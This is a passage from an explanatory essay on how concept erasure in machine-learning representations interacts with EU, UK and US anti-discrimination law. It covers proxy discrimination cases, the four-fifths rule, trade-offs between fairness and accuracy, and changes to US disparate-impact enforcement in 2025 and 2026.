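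A conditional audit can also detect an eraser that makes the attribute easier to predict. One method proposed for medical embeddings subtracts the average difference between images with and without the attribute. On the RAD-DINO embeddings, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. Most of the average difference came from the collapsed lungs, not the tubes, so subtracting it from every image with a tube shifted those images away from others with the same diagnosis and made them easier to identify.

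### Partial removal and biased labels

The impossibility results concern exact independence, but an employer may accept approximate independence. Zhao and Gordon show that if selection rates may differ by some gap, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls to |β| minus that gap. In the applicant pool, allowing a gap of 20 percentage points lowers the minimum overall error from 15% to 5%.

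In practice, removal can reduce accuracy even less, because real models already make errors. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They also trained an adversary to predict sex from each network's last hidden layer, and varied how strongly they penalised the network when the adversary succeeded.

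| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Gap in positive predictions between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Removing more than four-fifths of the gap added only 0.9 percentage points of error. Increasing the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points but barely changed the gap. The theoretical minimum had little influence here because, even without the adversary, the two groups' error rates summed to 27.5%, well above the 19.7% that exact independence would require. The network could therefore change whom it misclassified without making many more mistakes.

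These figures measure gaps in decisions, and a smaller gap does not show that sex can no longer be predicted from the representation. But erasure also tends to reduce accuracy only slightly at first, as the results for LEOPARD in the previous section showed. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) describes the range of accuracy and independence that any representation can achieve. Exact independence is one extreme of that range, and an engineer can choose to stop short of it.

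The results also take the task label as given. Suppose that 225 men and 225 women in the applicant pool are truly qualified, but prejudiced assessors recorded 75 unqualified men as qualified and 75 qualified women as unqualified. The records would show the same 300 men and 150 women as before, and β would still be 0.3. An employer who selected the 450 truly qualified people would satisfy independence and make no real mistakes, yet the error rate measured against the records would be 15%.

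In that case, the "legitimate information" that erasure destroys is the assessors' prejudice. Task-conditional LEACE would preserve it, because the method permits any information about sex that the recorded label carries. LEACE would remove its linear trace. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the label is trustworthy, which cannot be determined from β or any probe.

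## When the law treats a proxy as the protected trait itself

Courts in the EU and the UK treat refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, even if the employer never mentions sex. They reason that pregnancy is so closely tied to sex that selecting on pregnancy amounts to selecting on sex. The classification matters because an employer can often justify indirect discrimination but almost never direct discrimination.

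*Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) quotes a 2009 UK Supreme Court judgment on a school's admissions policy, according to which direct discrimination can arise in two ways. Either the ground for the decision is "inherently racial", however benign the motive, or the decision-maker acted for a "subjectively racial" reason. Proxies inside a representation mainly raise concerns about inherent discrimination, because a model can apply a criterion that nobody chose or noticed.

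### Pregnancy and retirement age

In the 1990 pregnancy case *Dekker*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a refusal to hire is discriminatory if its fundamental reason applies to only one sex, according to the summary in inimoigustegiid.ee's *Case C-177/88 Dekker*. Only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, so the refusal was direct discrimination. The employer could not justify it by the cost of maternity leave.

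The leading UK case, *James v Eastleigh*, dates from the same year and concerned a swimming pool that was free for anyone who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone under 60 paid and everyone 65 or over swam free, so the rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64 because of its link to sex.

UK judges have since described this as an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the trait. As Weerts and colleagues explain, everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. With A = 1 for men, the condition in *James* is

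P(A=1 | disadvantaged by the criterion) = 1

The reverse probability, P(disadvantaged | A=1), can be small. Most men were not between 60 and 64, and this did not help the council.

The council's motive did not matter either. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, stress that UK direct discrimination requires no hostile intent. They add that deleting the protected attribute from a model is no defence if the model uses an exact proxy for it.

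When same-sex couples could not marry, courts treated a requirement to be married as direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. Being unmarried is an imperfect proxy for being gay, because many unmarried people are heterosexual. The courts relied on a much closer proxy, being legally unable to marry one's partner.

### The looser link in EU law

The CJEU asks whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, and it has sometimes found such a link even when the two did not correspond exactly. *WABE* (Joined Cases C‑804/18 and C‑341/19, 2021) dealt with two German employers: WABE, which ran childcare centres, and Müller, a drugstore chain. Müller told a sales assistant who wore an Islamic headscarf to come to work without conspicuous, large signs of political, philosophical or religious belief (Tobler, 2021).

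The court held that a ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, because everyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban limited to large signs was "liable to constitute direct discrimination", because some religions require a large sign such as a head covering (ruling reproduced in Law & Religion UK, *Hijabs and employment in the CJEU*, 2021). Weerts and colleagues point out that people can also wear large signs for political reasons. The ban could therefore disadvantage people who had no religious duty to wear one, and the UK formula would not obviously cover it.

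The CJEU was much stricter about ethnic origin in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish car-loan company asked Ismar Huskic for extra proof of identity because his driving licence gave his birthplace as Bosnia and Herzegovina. Huskic was a Danish citizen, and the company did not ask his Danish-born partner, who applied with him, for extra proof. The court found no direct discrimination because ethnic origin depends on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language and culture, and country of birth is at most one of them. A court also cannot presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

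The court clarified this rule in December 2025, in a case about Danish public housing. Danish law requires plans to reduce family housing in certain poor neighbourhoods if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Tenants can lose their homes as a result. Math (2026) reports in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* that Denmark argued the category was based only on country of birth and citizenship, as in *Jyske Finans*, and covered 88% of the world's population.

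The CJEU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on the judgment, confirms that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough alone to establish ethnic origin. But a broader criterion can be inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups. The court regarded the Danish category as a "complex combination of criteria", which included a person's birthplace and their parents' birthplaces and nationalities.

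In *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, De Vries and Ganty (2026) welcome the second point and criticise the first. They argue that a surname or a skin colour can by itself be the reason for treating someone badly, and that a government could exploit the court's rule by building a policy around a single formally unprotected feature. The rule gives less protection to a model that uses a learned representation, since such a model normally combines hundreds of features.

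The Danish case also shows that a proxy can lead to direct discrimination even when many of the people it harms lack the trait. Up to half the residents of an affected neighbourhood may have no "non-Western" background, and they face the same risk of eviction. Under the ruling, set out in FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law discriminates directly if the decision to adopt it was based on the ethnic origin of most residents and it treats all residents worse than those of comparable areas. The court had taken the same approach in *CHEZ* (2015), where a claimant who was not Roma challenged a Bulgarian electricity company's practice of mounting meters higher up in a mainly Roma district. In both cases the reason for adopting the measure was decisive, so a court could look at policy papers and public statements as well as the criterion itself.

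The CJEU left the final decision to the Danish courts. De Vries and Ganty thought its guidance left those courts very little room to find no direct discrimination. On 23 November 2026, however, Denmark's Supreme Court held that the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity (Højesteret, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet*, 2026). That case concerned evictions in Helsingør (CBS News, *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"*, 2026). If experts and a supreme court can disagree about a criterion written in plain words in a statute, an employer can hardly be sure how a court would classify a combination of numbers in an embedding.

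### Why predictive value is no excuse

Direct discrimination has no justification stage because of how the law defines it. The EU directives define indirect discrimination as a particular disadvantage "unless" a legitimate aim and proportionate means justify it, but their definition of direct discrimination has no such clause. There are a few narrow exceptions elsewhere, for example where a job genuinely requires someone with the characteristic, and both EU and UK law treat age more leniently.

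Once a claimant has proved that an inextricable proxy led to worse treatment, it does not help an employer to show that the proxy predicts well. Sex helps to predict insurance claims, but the CJEU ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could not use it to set premiums. Sargeant and Magnusson state the general principle that the ban applies even if the groups truly differ in risk, ability or merit.

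This limits what counts as legitimate information. Earlier sections measured the harm from erasure by how much worse a model predicts the task label Y. If part of that accuracy comes from an inextricable proxy, the employer was never entitled to that part. A hospital or a bank cannot keep such a proxy just because removing it would lower accuracy by five points.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

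Weerts and colleagues turn the case law into two questions about a model:

1. Does it contain a criterion, or a set of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic? (Proxy capacity.)
2. Does it apply that criterion in a way that leads to worse treatment? (Proxy use.)

For capacity, they argue that the courts look for a deterministic relationship, and that a probable one would support only a claim of indirect discrimination. Judges often ask whether the claimant would have been treated better but for the characteristic. The man at the swimming pool would have reached retirement age but for his sex, and the Muslim sales assistant would not have worn a headscarf but for her religion.

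The reason for a correlation matters too. Weerts and colleagues discuss an argument by two US law professors, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who distinguish features that predict an outcome because of the protected trait from features that merely correlate with the trait. Membership of a support group for Huntington's disease predicts medical costs because members tend to carry the gene. By contrast, suppose that education makes people both less religious and more varied in their vocabulary. A hiring model that uses vocabulary to predict qualifications would disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would be useful because of its link to education. Concept erasure does not make this distinction, so an eraser for religion would remove everything that correlates with belief, including information in vocabulary that helps predict qualifications.

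Proxy use requires more than a but-for connection. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who steals from a bag in the changing room. She could not have done so if she had been a man, but the gym dismisses her because of the theft, not her sex. A significant influence on the worse treatment is enough, however, even if the proxy is not the sole or main cause. A lower score from an algorithm can count as worse treatment.

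An auditor can test whether a model uses a proxy by changing the proxy and seeing whether the output changes. This is easy for a named feature, such as the word "women's" in a résumé. It is much harder for writing style or skin colour in a photograph, because the auditor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in that trait. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, may show that a model responds to pixels in a person's face, but not whether it responds to skin colour or to something else in the same place.

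Several features can together form an inextricable proxy. In the earlier example of a formerly all-boys school, attendance and age jointly identify men. Phone location data is a more realistic case. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to within a metre, which is precise enough to tell a men's toilet from a women's. An algorithm that maximises clicks could learn to use visits to these toilets, or to places of worship, without anyone intending it. Courts have not yet decided how complicated a combination they will accept as a proxy.

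Weerts and colleagues suggest finding such combinations by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the suspect features, using the same type of model that makes the decisions. If the employer uses a neural network, a linear probe is too weak a test. The search must also cover subgroups, because a proxy for a subgroup such as men aged 60 to 64 is enough for a claim. But testing many combinations in many subgroups will produce some perfect matches by chance.

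### The census example

The Adult dataset, the 1994 US census data mentioned earlier, shows how an overall statistic can hide an exact proxy. Weerts and colleagues computed the mutual information between sex and each of six other variables for 48,842 people. The highest score was 0.271, for a person's relationship to the householder. Their counts reproduce that score only with natural logarithms, which make the highest possible score for sex in this dataset about 0.635. Knowing the relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, which makes the link look weaker than it is.

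The contingency table, which counts each combination, is more revealing.

| Relationship entry | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

"Husband" and "wife" cover 45% of the people and correctly identify the sex of all but four of them. The last three entries are weak predictors of sex. The single score averages the near-perfect categories with the uninformative ones, but a man whom a model scores lower for being a husband could base a claim on that category alone. Weerts and colleagues consider "husband" and "wife" almost certainly inextricable proxies because the words themselves are gendered.

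A perfect match in the data is not enough for the law to treat a proxy as the protected trait itself. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, yet Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept the link. The sample is tiny. Even if 12% of Laos-born residents belonged to other groups, a random sample of 23 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The link also lacks a causal explanation like the one for "husband", and *Jyske Finans* rules out inferring ethnicity from birthplace alone.

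### Neutral proxies in US law

In the United States, using a variable that correlates with a protected trait is disparate treatment chiefly when someone chose the variable because of that trait. The Supreme Court restricted race-based university admissions in 2023 and said that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) explains that universities may still recruit by family income or languages spoken, although both correlate with race. A university that chose the same variables to admit fewer members of one race would break the law.

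Fagan illustrates the problem with an invented bank. Its model predicts loan defaults from two facts, whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts lose all their predictive power. They had predicted default only because they indicated divorce. US law forbids lenders to refuse credit because of marital status, but the bank may still use the two facts if it does not intend to exclude divorced people, subject to the separate rules on disparate impact. The official commentary on the lending regulation states that a lender may seek credit information that indirectly discloses marital status.

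A US court can sometimes infer discriminatory intent from the proxy itself. Fagan quotes the Supreme Court's remark that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews". A court might draw the same inference from a variable that tracks race closely and contributes little to any lawful goal. But Fagan finds no clear legal test for how strong the correlation must be.

The same model can therefore have a different legal status in the US than in the EU or UK. If a neural network learns by itself to penalise pregnancy-related words, a US claimant would have trouble proving intent from the penalty alone, since nobody chose those words because of sex, while an EU or UK claimant would not need to prove intent.

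### Rules that mention proxies by name

Some recent US rules refer to proxies explicitly. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, use the broad definition quoted earlier, under which a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait counts as a proxy. They prohibit an employer from using an automated system or a selection criterion, including a proxy, only if it discriminates on a protected basis, and the employer can still raise the usual defences.

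A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It separately bars them from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes", but does not define "proxy". Using zip codes to calculate commuting distance is probably lawful if distance is all the calculation measures, but an employer whose model has learned racial patterns from zip codes is in a weaker legal position, even if no one intended it to.

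The US Department of Justice's July 2025 guidance for recipients of federal funds has a section on "unlawful proxies", aimed mainly at diversity programmes. It describes neutral criteria as unlawful when an organisation selects them because they correlate with a protected trait, or uses them intending to favour or disfavour a group. Its examples include requirements for "lived experience" and recruitment that targets areas because of their racial make-up. The guidance is not itself binding law, and its emphasis on purpose matches the federal approach to disparate treatment.

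All three rules concern how an employer uses a proxy. An employer does not break any of them merely by storing résumé embeddings from which a probe could recover race or a zip code.

### Applying the tests to an erased representation

The admissions embeddings described at the beginning predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.996. Under the framework of Weerts and colleagues, this does not establish either element of direct discrimination. It suggests that some combination of the roughly 1,000 numbers is close to an exact proxy for gender, but not that the admissions model relies on that combination or that anyone is worse off as a result. Being able to recover gender is therefore a reason to investigate, but not a breach in itself. Sargeant and Magnusson likewise note that UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic.

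A certificate of linear guardedness does not protect an employer either. In the earlier four-point example, every linear probe for sex has an AUROC of 0.5, yet an employer who rejects everyone with x₁ + x₂ above 1 rejects half the men and no women. This linear rule disadvantages only men, which is the pattern in *James*. The claimant would still have to explain why only men have such scores, which could be difficult when x₁ and x₂ don't correspond to named features.

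The opposite rule, hiring only the people above 1, excludes every woman but also the other half of the men, so disadvantage no longer corresponds exactly to being a woman. Under the UK formula, the women would probably have to claim indirect discrimination, which is odd because the disparity is just as large.

Full statistical independence does rule out an exact proxy. If half the applicants are men and X′ is independent of sex, then about half of the people rejected by any rule based on X′ alone will be men. But this protection can disappear if the employer also uses another input. The previous section described an X′ that is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, and 0 for everyone else. This X′ is independent of sex when exactly half of each sex is qualified, but an employer who rejects only the qualified applicants whose X′ is 1 will reject only men.

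Near-independence can also still allow unlawful discrimination, because the law protects individuals and most audits measure averages. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, ten of the women are pregnant, and an eraser has removed all information about sex except a feature that is 1 for those ten and 0 for the other 990 applicants. A probe for sex would have an AUROC of just 0.51. If the employer rejected the ten and accepted everyone else, the selection rates would be 100% for men and 98% for women. Although these rates are nearly equal, each of the ten women would have the same claim as in *Dekker*.

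LEACE might not remove this number either. If other parts of the representation reveal each applicant's sex, LEACE can equalise the averages by adding 0.01 to men's numbers and subtracting 0.01 from women's. Pregnant applicants would then have a value of 0.99, and everyone else would have 0.01 or less.

An employer who wants protection from a direct discrimination claim should therefore probe for sex or race and test separately for known inextricable proxies, such as pregnancy or gendered words for a spouse. It should then check whether changing those proxies alters the final decision. An eraser that targets pregnancy would be more useful here than one that removes 99% of the information about sex.

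### How far direct discrimination reaches algorithms

Sargeant and Magnusson reject, for the UK, the assumption that direct discrimination rarely matters for algorithms. They attribute this assumption, which much of the literature has made, to the dominance of US law. They rely on a 2023 article by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, which argued that direct discrimination is significantly wider than disparate treatment.

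These three scholars also co-wrote the paper by Weerts and colleagues, which makes the claim look more modest in practice. Most earlier work had assumed that a proxy could count as the protected trait if the statistical link between them was strong enough. If courts insist on a deterministic link, the typical proxy in an embedding, built from hundreds of weak correlations, will usually fall outside direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues warn against treating their framework as a clearance test, since a model that passes could still discriminate directly in some other way.

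The but-for question is also disputed. Critics in philosophy and social science object that a person's race or sex cannot be changed while everything else about them stays the same. On this view, asking how a model would have scored the same applicant if they were of another race misunderstands what race is. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge the objection but follow the courts, which routinely compare claimants with a hypothetical person who lacks the characteristic.

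The largest uncertainty concerns subjective discrimination. If prejudiced assessors gave women low scores and a model learned to reproduce them, it is unclear whether the model's decisions are also "on grounds of" sex. Judges have decided cases about unconscious human bias largely by intuition, and Weerts and colleagues find no test in those cases that could be applied to a machine. If a court accepted that the model had discriminated in this way, the women would not need to find an exact proxy, because a set of weak proxies that transmitted the assessors' prejudice could be enough.

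## When the law judges a proxy by its effects

A model that relies on hundreds of weak proxies can be unlawful even if none of them counts as the protected trait itself. Under EU and UK indirect discrimination law and US disparate impact law, a claimant doesn't have to prove intent or find an exact proxy.

### Griggs and the US test

The US rule dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The diploma was only a loose proxy for race, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power still lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work. The court held that Congress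 had aimed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

In 1991 Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the part of the Act that covers employment. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
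2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

The first step normally requires the claimant to identify which part of the hiring process caused the disparity. That would be nearly impossible with a model that adds up 1,000 numbers that have no individual meaning. But Title VII treats the whole process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

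Many employers fail at the second step. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a trucking company that rejected women solely because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, obtained relief for them in 2021, when Burrows was its chair.

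### Disadvantage and justification in the EU and UK

In EU and UK law, the claimant must show that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer must then prove that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU directives require the means to be appropriate, meaning that they serve the aim, and necessary, meaning that less harmful means would not achieve it. UK tribunals also weigh the harm to the group against the employer's need, so a small gain in accuracy may not justify a large disparity.

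There is no separate third step. As part of its justification, the employer must prove that no less discriminatory model would have been good enough, whereas US law requires the claimant to prove that one would have been.

Claimants don't have to explain why the disadvantage occurs. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to qualify for promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew the reason. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants only had to show that the test caused the disadvantage. The same reasoning would help someone whom a model rejected because of an embedding, even if neither the claimant nor the employer can say what the relevant numbers represent.

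EU law also has no fixed statistical threshold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell write in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that the legislation is deliberately general, and courts decide case by case how large a disparity must be and whom to compare. They value this flexibility, but warn that it lets a firm choose whichever fairness measure makes its own system look best.

### The four-fifths calculation

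In the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, an employer who hires exactly the qualified people takes 300 men and 150 women. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives

0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a definition of discrimination. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. In this pool the gap is more than nine standard errors, too wide for chance to explain. If an employer hired six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could explain.

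A ratio above 0.8 doesn't make a decision lawful either. The employer in the previous section who rejected ten women for being pregnant and accepted everyone else had a ratio of 0.98.

With 450 places, an employer could reach a ratio of 0.8 by hiring 250 men and 200 women, but it would have to reject 50 qualified men and hire 50 unqualified women. Disparate-impact law does not require this, and choosing people by sex to reach the ratio would normally be disparate treatment.

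The size of the disparity also depends on which people are compared. Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as a common baseline for EU cases. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Women make up 64% of those rejected and 33% of those hired in the whole pool, but there is no disparity among people with the same qualification status, because they all receive the same decision.

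The second comparison is fair only if the employer's definition of "qualified" is fair. If Duke Power had counted only people with diplomas as qualified, a comparison within that group would have hidden the barrier the claimants were challenging. The choice between LEACE and task-conditional LEACE raises the same question about the task label, but in a lawsuit a judge decides whether the qualification is a proper basis for comparison.

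### How an employer could justify the disparity

The employer would argue that its task label measures the ability to do the job and that its model predicts the label accurately. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related validity: scores correlate with important elements of work behaviour.
- Content validity: the test samples important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
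- Construct validity: the test measures a characteristic that matters for performing the job successfully.

A model that uses embeddings would usually need the first kind, since its inputs do not correspond to tasks or named abilities. If the labels are assessors' past scores, a high AUROC shows only that the model reproduces the assessors' opinions, but *Griggs* requires a connection with the work.

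If the evidence is sound and the employer hires exactly the qualified people, a claimant has little to propose as an alternative, because any change in who gets the 450 jobs would replace a qualified person with an unqualified one. The claimant could still challenge the label used to define who is qualified.

Real models make mistakes, so an alternative is more likely to exist. In the invented figures below, the employer's original model favours men. An engineer then removes from the representation the information about sex that qualification doesn't already provide, and refits the model. The employer fills 450 places with each version.

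| | Original model | Erased model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men hired (of 300) | 270 | 240 |
| Qualified women hired (of 150) | 99 | 120 |
| Unqualified men hired (of 200) | 60 | 33 |
| Unqualified women hired (of 350) | 21 | 57 |
| Hires who are qualified | 82% | 80% |
| Selection rates, men and women | 66% and 24% | 55% and 35% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The erased model hires 57 more women and nine fewer qualified people. A claimant would argue that the model serves the employer's purpose nearly as well with much less disparity. Zhao and Gordon found a similar trade-off in their income study.

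In the United States, "nearly as well" might not be enough. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an alternative must match the original in both cost and effectiveness, and that the employer should win if either is "reasonably debatable". On that view, a loss of two percentage points would be enough to defeat the claim.

The opinion takes part of this standard from *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). But in 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. Four justices had already used similar language in 1988, so the history is inconclusive. Still, a court could accept a somewhat less accurate alternative.

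The claimant could also argue that the two models are equally good and the difference is noise. If the employer had tested each model on a separate pool of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, larger than the difference itself. This uncertainty works against whichever side has the burden of proof. A US claimant must show that the erased model is equally effective, and may fail for lack of data. A UK or EU employer must show that the original model was necessary, and would have to explain why nine qualified hires out of 450 justify so large a disadvantage to women.

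At the third step, Title VII makes an employer liable only if it refuses the alternative. An employer that tests an eraser, finds that it works nearly as well and then doesn't use it has therefore produced evidence for a future claimant. This may discourage some employers from testing erasers, although a claimant's expert could run the same experiment if a court ordered the employer to hand over its data.

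### Erasure is neither a duty nor a defence

Effects-based rules do not require an employer to remove a legitimate feature just because it correlates with a protected trait. Suppose nearly everyone with a certain welding certificate is a man. A shipyard may still require the certificate if the job needs that skill and no equally good, less exclusionary test exists. Showing that a probe can recover sex from the certificate adds nothing to a discrimination claim, because the disparity in hiring is already visible.

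Erasure also does not excuse a disparity that remains. The erased model in the table above still has a ratio of 0.65, well below four-fifths, and the employer would have to justify that ratio just as it would have had to justify 0.36. Chance performance by a linear probe for sex does not show how many women the employer hired or whether its criteria are job-related, which are the relevant questions.

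Making X′ completely independent of sex would help more, because decisions based on X′ alone would then have no sex disparity to justify, apart from any that arose by chance. However, this covers only the attribute that the engineer erased, so the decisions could still be associated with race or age.

Erasure also covers only the stage of hiring that uses X′. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion in a state agency failed a written exam more often than white candidates did. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse the exam. By the same logic, an employer who erases sex from its final ranking model is still responsible for an earlier filter that excluded women before the model ranked them.

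### Federal enforcement at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). The order directs all agencies to give such enforcement low priority (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). It also directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the corresponding regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.

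Several departments have since removed these regulations:

- The Justice Department rescinded its own in December 2025.
- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its rules "prohibit only intentional discrimination", as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department followed in July. Its change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
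- The Department of Health and Human Services also issued a final rule in 2026, the subject of KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, cut back on disparate impact in August, as Appel (2026) reports in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.

The Title VI changes matter most because the Title VI effects rule existed only in agency regulations, and the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations. If a university's admissions model disadvantages applicants of one race without anyone intending it, the Education Department will no longer investigate that effect as discrimination, and the applicants cannot bring their own Title VI claim.

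In employment, Congress put the rule in the statute, so an agency cannot repeal it. The EEOC has instead changed its guidance and enforcement. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the agency that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers break down their workforces by race and sex. These reports help investigators find disparities. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

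The four-fifths rule may be withdrawn next. The EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's published agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, although no final rule had appeared when the National Law Review described the plan. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

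### What private claimants and states can still do

None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), says the Justice Department's opinion does not bind federal courts or override Supreme Court decisions. Rejected applicants can still sue, and the firm advises employers to keep validating their selection criteria.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent such case about AI. Job applicants claim that screening tools from Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, discriminated against them. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

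The age claims rest on a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. Workday argues that California's civil rights laws do not apply, a position the judge called "odd," according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

Housing law is similar to employment law on this point. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot reverse that reading by changing its own regulations.

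Legal protection is less secure for credit applicants, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unintended effects. Lenders and courts have relied on regulations from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has now changed them. Fair housing groups sued over the changes in May 2026, ABC News reports. The bank in Fagan's example, which used surname changes and joint accounts to predict default, therefore faces less risk from federal regulators than it did two years ago. A divorced applicant would have to persuade a court that the statute itself covers unintended effects.

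State law may provide the firmest protection. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The signatories include California and Illinois, whose rules on automated hiring the previous section described. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it signals that these states intend to enforce existing ones. The executive order directs the U.S. Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules, so this protection could also end up in court.

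### Do effects-based duties push firms to decide by race?

The main objection to disparate-impact law is that it encourages the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their decisions until the numbers look balanced.

The chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). After white candidates did better than others on a promotion exam for firefighters, New Haven feared a disparate-impact claim and discarded the results. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was race discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

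The pool of 1,000 illustrates this pressure. An employer who hires 250 men and 200 women from it passes the four-fifths test, but one who hires the 450 qualified people may need a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" pieces of documentation for such a study, depending on the method.

The opinion would therefore keep disparate impact only to detect hidden intent. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are job-related, and would impose liability only on practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". It argues that *Griggs* fits this reading because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

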